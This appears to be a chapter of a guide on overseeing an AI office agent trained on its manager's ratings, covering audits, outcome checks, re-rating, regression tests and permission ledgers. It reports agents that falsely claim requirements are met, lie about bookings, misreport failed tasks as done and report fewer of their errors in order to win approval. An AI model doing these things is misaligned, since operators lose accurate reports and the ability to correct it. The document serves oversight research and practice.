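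Even after a clean audit, the agent could still be doing a lot of harm, since 5% of 1,200 monthly actions is 60. The audit is especially likely to miss harm in rare situations. Suppose the agent mishandles every first payment to a new supplier, and such payments make up one action in 200. That is six bad payments a month, yet a random sample of 59 actions has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The manager can address this by treating risky actions as a separate group. Inspecting all six of these payments would take half an hour a month.

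Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, recommend a similar mixture for AI companies, whose staff would have to explain AI-written work to an independent auditor. Some of the work would be chosen at random and the rest by signs of risk. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would find at least one case 99% of the time, but rare failures need the targeted checks. No company has yet tried the scheme.

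### Comparing ratings with outcomes

Software can check some outcomes for every action without taking the manager's time. It can check whether a booking exists, whether a supplier wrote back to ask for missing details, or whether the manager later undid an edit. The most valuable failures to find are those the manager praised, because the agent is learning the wrong lesson from them. If the manager gave good ratings to 20 bookings last month and the railway has no record of three of them, the software should remove those three ratings from the training data and tell the manager.

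The check has to cover the result itself. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested a free signal that showed only whether a conversation had run to its normal end. It would have caught 3.5% of 1,485 failures. In the rest, the conversation ended normally but the task was not done.

An outcome check can also mark an agent down for doing what the person asked. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on website tasks that simulated users with different backgrounds requested in their own words. In 1,230 cases, the agent scored lower than it had on the plainly worded original task. In 11.2% of these cases, the automatic check counted it as a failure when the agent stopped before the last step because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review. If an office manager writes "show me before you book", the check needs to take that instruction into account.

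Other outcomes are ambiguous. An edit may be left in place because it was good or because nobody reread it, and a booking can exist but be for the wrong day. Outcome checks therefore suit facts such as dates, payments and recipients, but not judgments such as whether a condolence note struck the right tone.

An agent that learns through memory can use outcomes to find faults in its notes. *Skill-V* (2026), a method for maintaining stored skills, looks for cases where a skill's success criteria don't match the actual outcome. For example, a skill for booking trains might count a task as finished when the confirmation page appears, even though some of those bookings turn out not to exist. Such mismatches show where the skill stops being reliable.

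### Asking a second reviewer

A second reviewer can find mistakes that the manager makes every time, such as approving invoices without opening the attachment. A small sample is enough to reveal a common mistake. If the manager overlooks a fault in 20% of the actions they approve, a colleague who checks ten approved actions has an 89% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per action, the check takes less than an hour.

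However, the colleague needs to see more than the manager saw, because another person reading the same cheerful message will probably believe it too. The three raters in *GAUGE* agreed closely with one another, but all three were misled. Of the conversations each rater found satisfying, between 58% and 64% had failed.

A language model did better with the full record, which included the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. It judged mainly whether the agent had followed the company's rules and solved the problem. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger set. A model that saw only the conversation and judged how satisfying it felt was no better than chance at telling successes from failures. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each model could see. But the two models also answered different questions,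 so the comparison cannot show whether the evidence or the question caused the difference. In either case, it makes sense to give the reviewer the log and ask whether the agent did what the manager requested.

AI reviewers have biases of their own. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured agents built on Claude models by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. When two agents were nearly equal, averaging four AI reviewers was no more accurate than using the best single reviewer. Both methods preferred the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs. AI reviews should also stay separate from training, because the booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered conversations stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

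A human reviewer has different drawbacks. The colleague will read the manager's mail, some of which may be confidential, and has no authority to overrule the manager on questions of taste. Second reviews are therefore best for work with a right answer.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

Someone who rates an action immediately has to guess how it will turn out, so the manager can rate a booking again after the trip. The repeated ratings described earlier test whether the manager is consistent, but this second rating should fall if the director missed the train.

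Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the difference with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the service immediately, then again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave a regret rate.

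Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on judgements that simulated customers made right after each conversation. The other half used one trained on judgements that the simulated customers made after seeing a likely outcome generated by a language model.

| What the chatbot learned from | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating with the outcome known | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
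| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was far worse than the other. The worse chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. Participants spent none of their own money and learned the truth within minutes, so the study shows how that information affects ratings but does not test the effect of a week's delay.

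In Li and colleagues' website tasks, simulated users also revised their opinions after seeing what had changed on the site. When the agent reported back, they mistook 56% of 800 failed tasks for completed ones. After they saw the evidence, that share fell to 27%.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested delayed rating with eight people over two weeks. A browser extension asked them to rate their chatbot conversations about everyday subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email appeared later, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 pairs and lowered it in 32 of those 40. One participant, relying on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, had assured colleagues by email that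 the policy was in force, and then learned that it had been repealed.

The evidence from this trial is weak. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), trust was one of five qualities tested, and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. But the effect was in the same direction as in the larger shopping experiment.

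Re-rating doesn't catch mistakes that the operator never discovers. An office manager who still thinks the invoice is in the right folder will praise the filing again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had given a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but it was still above average when they had come to hold false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

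The office manager could re-rate two bookings a week after the trips are over. If the change in rating varied by about 1.5 points from case to case, detecting a fall as large as the one in the shopping study would take 15 pairs of ratings, or nearly two months. The software should choose the bookings at random and show the manager what happened on each trip, because a manager who re-rates only the trips they remember will mostly re-rate trips that went badly.

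### Testing each update

A regression test runs a fixed set of earlier tasks on the new version of an agent to check that it can still do them. The office agent might have 50 such tasks, run in a copy of the mailbox from which it cannot send anything. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) similarly tests agents once before they learn anything and again after each of five chances to update, and measures whether learning one task has made them worse at another.

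Several systems act on the results automatically. *MemSkill* (2026) saves a copy of the agent's skills after every round of changes and returns to the best copy so far if the new one does worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes others that keep a rewritten skill only if it passes tests on tasks not used in the rewriting. SkillPivot, the method in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), uses a check that takes less compute, in which a language model compares the old and new text of a skill. SkillPivot keeps the old text if the new one drops or weakens a useful rule without good reason. This check can find a missing rule, but it can't show how the agent will behave.

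On a set of fifty tasks, an agent that normally passes 90% will usually score between about 41 and 49 by chance, so a fall from 45 to 43 is weak evidence that the agent has got worse. Some tests, such as one that checks whether the agent pays the same invoice twice, should therefore block an update after a single failure.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that such tests protect only the skills they cover. For example, Williams and colleagues' standard sycophancy tests missed the lies about bookings. Tests also go out of date. If the manager switches from fast trains to cheap ones, the correct new behaviour will fail the old test. Tang and colleagues therefore call for test sets with version numbers, so that anyone can see which standard an update had to meet.

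### Warning signs

If approval rises while outcomes stay flat or get worse, the agent may be seeking its rater's approval rather than better results. In simulated training, Liang and colleagues saw satisfaction climb steadily as the real benefit to customers fell. Satisfaction can also barely change when performance drops. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired an agent, for instance by limiting the length of its replies, and its success rate dropped from 66% to 5% while satisfaction scores hardly moved.

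Another sign is a fall in the number of failures the agent reports. The agent may just be failing less often, so the software should compare its reports with the errors in the log. If the log shows 30 errors in both March and June, and the agent mentioned 28 of them in March but only 15 in June, it has become less candid. Li and colleagues found that misreporting is associated with better ratings. Excluding stops that users had requested, simulated users believed the task was done in 55% of misreported failures, compared with 41% of other failures.

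If the agent decides for itself when to request ratings, a growing share of requests after easy tasks is also a warning.

These signs differ in how quickly they appear. To detect a rise in approval from 70% to 85%, the manager would need about 120 ratings from before a change and another 120 from after it, or two months of ratings for each period. The drop in reported errors is clear within a month because it requires no ratings. All of these signs can have innocent causes, and none of these studies measured how often they would be false alarms for a single operator. Any of these signs is a good reason to inspect more of the agent's work, starting with the kind of task where it appeared.

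### Tracing and reversing changes

When an audit finds a fault, the manager needs to know where it came from. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test system that stores each skill as a numbered version and links the log of every task to the version in use. An office agent could also record the ratings and corrections behind each version. If the manager then realised that a thumbs up for the 7:02 was a mistake, the software could list every rule that relied on it and every booking made under those rules. If the ratings are used to train the model's weights instead, the record can identify only the update that included the mistaken rating.

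The record is of little use unless the software also keeps earlier versions of the agent. When an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because it still had the previous model. For an agent with a memory, a daily copy of its notes takes up almost no space. The manager should be able to restore an earlier copy without the developer's help.

The software must also confirm that a rating came from the operator. A supplier who writes "perfect, thank you" may have gained at the manager's expense. The agent should learn only from ratings that arrive through the manager's own signed-in account, and it should ask for confirmation before one rating changes anything expensive. This is a sensible precaution, but it is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

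### Limits that ratings may not loosen

Some rules should stay in force however the manager rates the agent's work. They include spending limits, access to accounts and files, and duties to other people, such as keeping a colleague's medical leave confidential. Tang and colleagues propose storing permissions in a ledger that is separate from everything the agent learns. The agent may revise its picture of the manager after any reaction, but the ledger changes only when the manager explicitly grants or withdraws a permission and the software verifies it. An action is available to the agent only if

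the ledger permits it, and P(loss > H) ≤ ε

where H is the largest loss the manager could accept and ε is a small probability. If the agent lacks permission, it can still ask for it.

The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, but a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for exceeding a €200 limit and gains 6 from the manager's delight at a first-class seat. Training will then teach the agent to exceed the limit. Under the ledger, the €210 ticket stays unavailable no matter how much praise it would earn. Tang and colleagues propose the ledger but have not tested it.

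One objection is that such limits override the person the agent is supposed to serve. If the manager has praised every €210 booking for a year, an agent that still stops at €200 to ask permission each time seems to ignore a clear preference, and it wastes the manager's time.

When a limit protects only the manager, the manager can change it at any time, for instance by raising it to €250 in the settings. The ledger only prevents the agent from inferring that decision from a series of thumbs up, each of which meant that one booking was welcome. People often reverse their own ratings, so a deliberate decision is much better evidence of what the manager will accept. The agent can also reduce the nuisance by pointing out the pattern and asking once whether to raise the limit.

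Duties to third parties need a different justification, because these limits do override the manager's wishes. For example, the manager may be pleased to learn why a colleague is on leave, but has no right to authorise the release of that information, whether by a rating or by a change in the settings. The employer or the law has to set these limits.

The objection does succeed against limits that the manager can't see, or can't change even though changing them would affect nobody else. A developer who sets a fixed price limit on the manager's own train tickets, for example, is substituting its judgement for the manager's. The agent should therefore show the manager every limit, who set it and who is allowed to change it.
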